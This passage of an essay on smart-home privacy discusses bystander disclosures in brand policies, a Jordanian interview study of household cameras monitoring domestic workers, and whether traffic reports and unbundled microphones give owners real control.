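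Labels and setup screens rarely reach bystanders. *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* (2025) examined the English-language privacy policies of major smart-home brands. Some policies acknowledged that the devices record people other than the owner, usually in obscure disclaimers intended to make the owner responsible, but they gave owners almost no guidance on how to meet that responsibility. A guest who wants to know what a smart speaker records therefore depends on a host who probably hasn't read the policy. Research that Do and colleagues cite also found that owners often treat bystanders' privacy as a secondary concern.

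*Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox* examines homes in Jordan where the owner of the cameras is also an employer. It draws on interviews with 30 people in 2022, including householders, domestic workers and officials, and 28 in 2025, after the country had passed a data protection law. Sixteen took part both times. In 2022 householders mostly justified cameras on safety grounds. By 2025 they also cited the law, which doesn't clearly define how its protections apply inside a private home. One householder said, "The law does not say we cannot use cameras."

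The workers had gained little. One said of a camera, "Nobody asked me", and another said he couldn't say anything about the monitoring. Many such workers are migrants who can't change employers without written permission. The interviews can't establish how common this is, and part of the change may come from the growing number of devices. But they show that knowing about a camera is of little use to a worker who can't refuse it. She works differently because she knows about the camera, which researchers could easily mistake for acceptance in a survey.

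### What people can do with the information

The value of a disclosure depends largely on what people can do if they dislike what they learn. A shopper who sees that one camera will get updates for two years and another for five can simply buy the second. She also has some reason to trust it, provided somebody checks the manufacturer's promise. With Candid Mic, a user can check the broken wire herself and close the case whenever she likes.

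A traffic report requires much more of the owner. If her home has 20 devices and each contacts six addresses, she has 120 decisions to make without knowing which addresses the heating needs to work. Khatun and colleagues suggest that devices should explain in plain language what would stop working if the owner blocked a communication, and perhaps learn her preferences and apply them to new devices. They concede that controls are tiring to use. Blocking advertising traffic by default would spare her most of these decisions, but it would cost the manufacturer money, whereas publishing the list of addresses costs almost nothing.

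Do and colleagues suggest removing the conflict of interest. A company could sell a smart speaker without a microphone, and the buyer could add one from a firm that earns nothing from recordings. Until such products exist, the owner of the mattress strip needs at least a way to stop the nightly upload while keeping the automatic heating. If she can do this, the strip's maker has given her a reason to trust it by telling her about the upload. If she can only throw the strip away, the notice mainly protects the manufacturer by letting it say that she knew about the upload.
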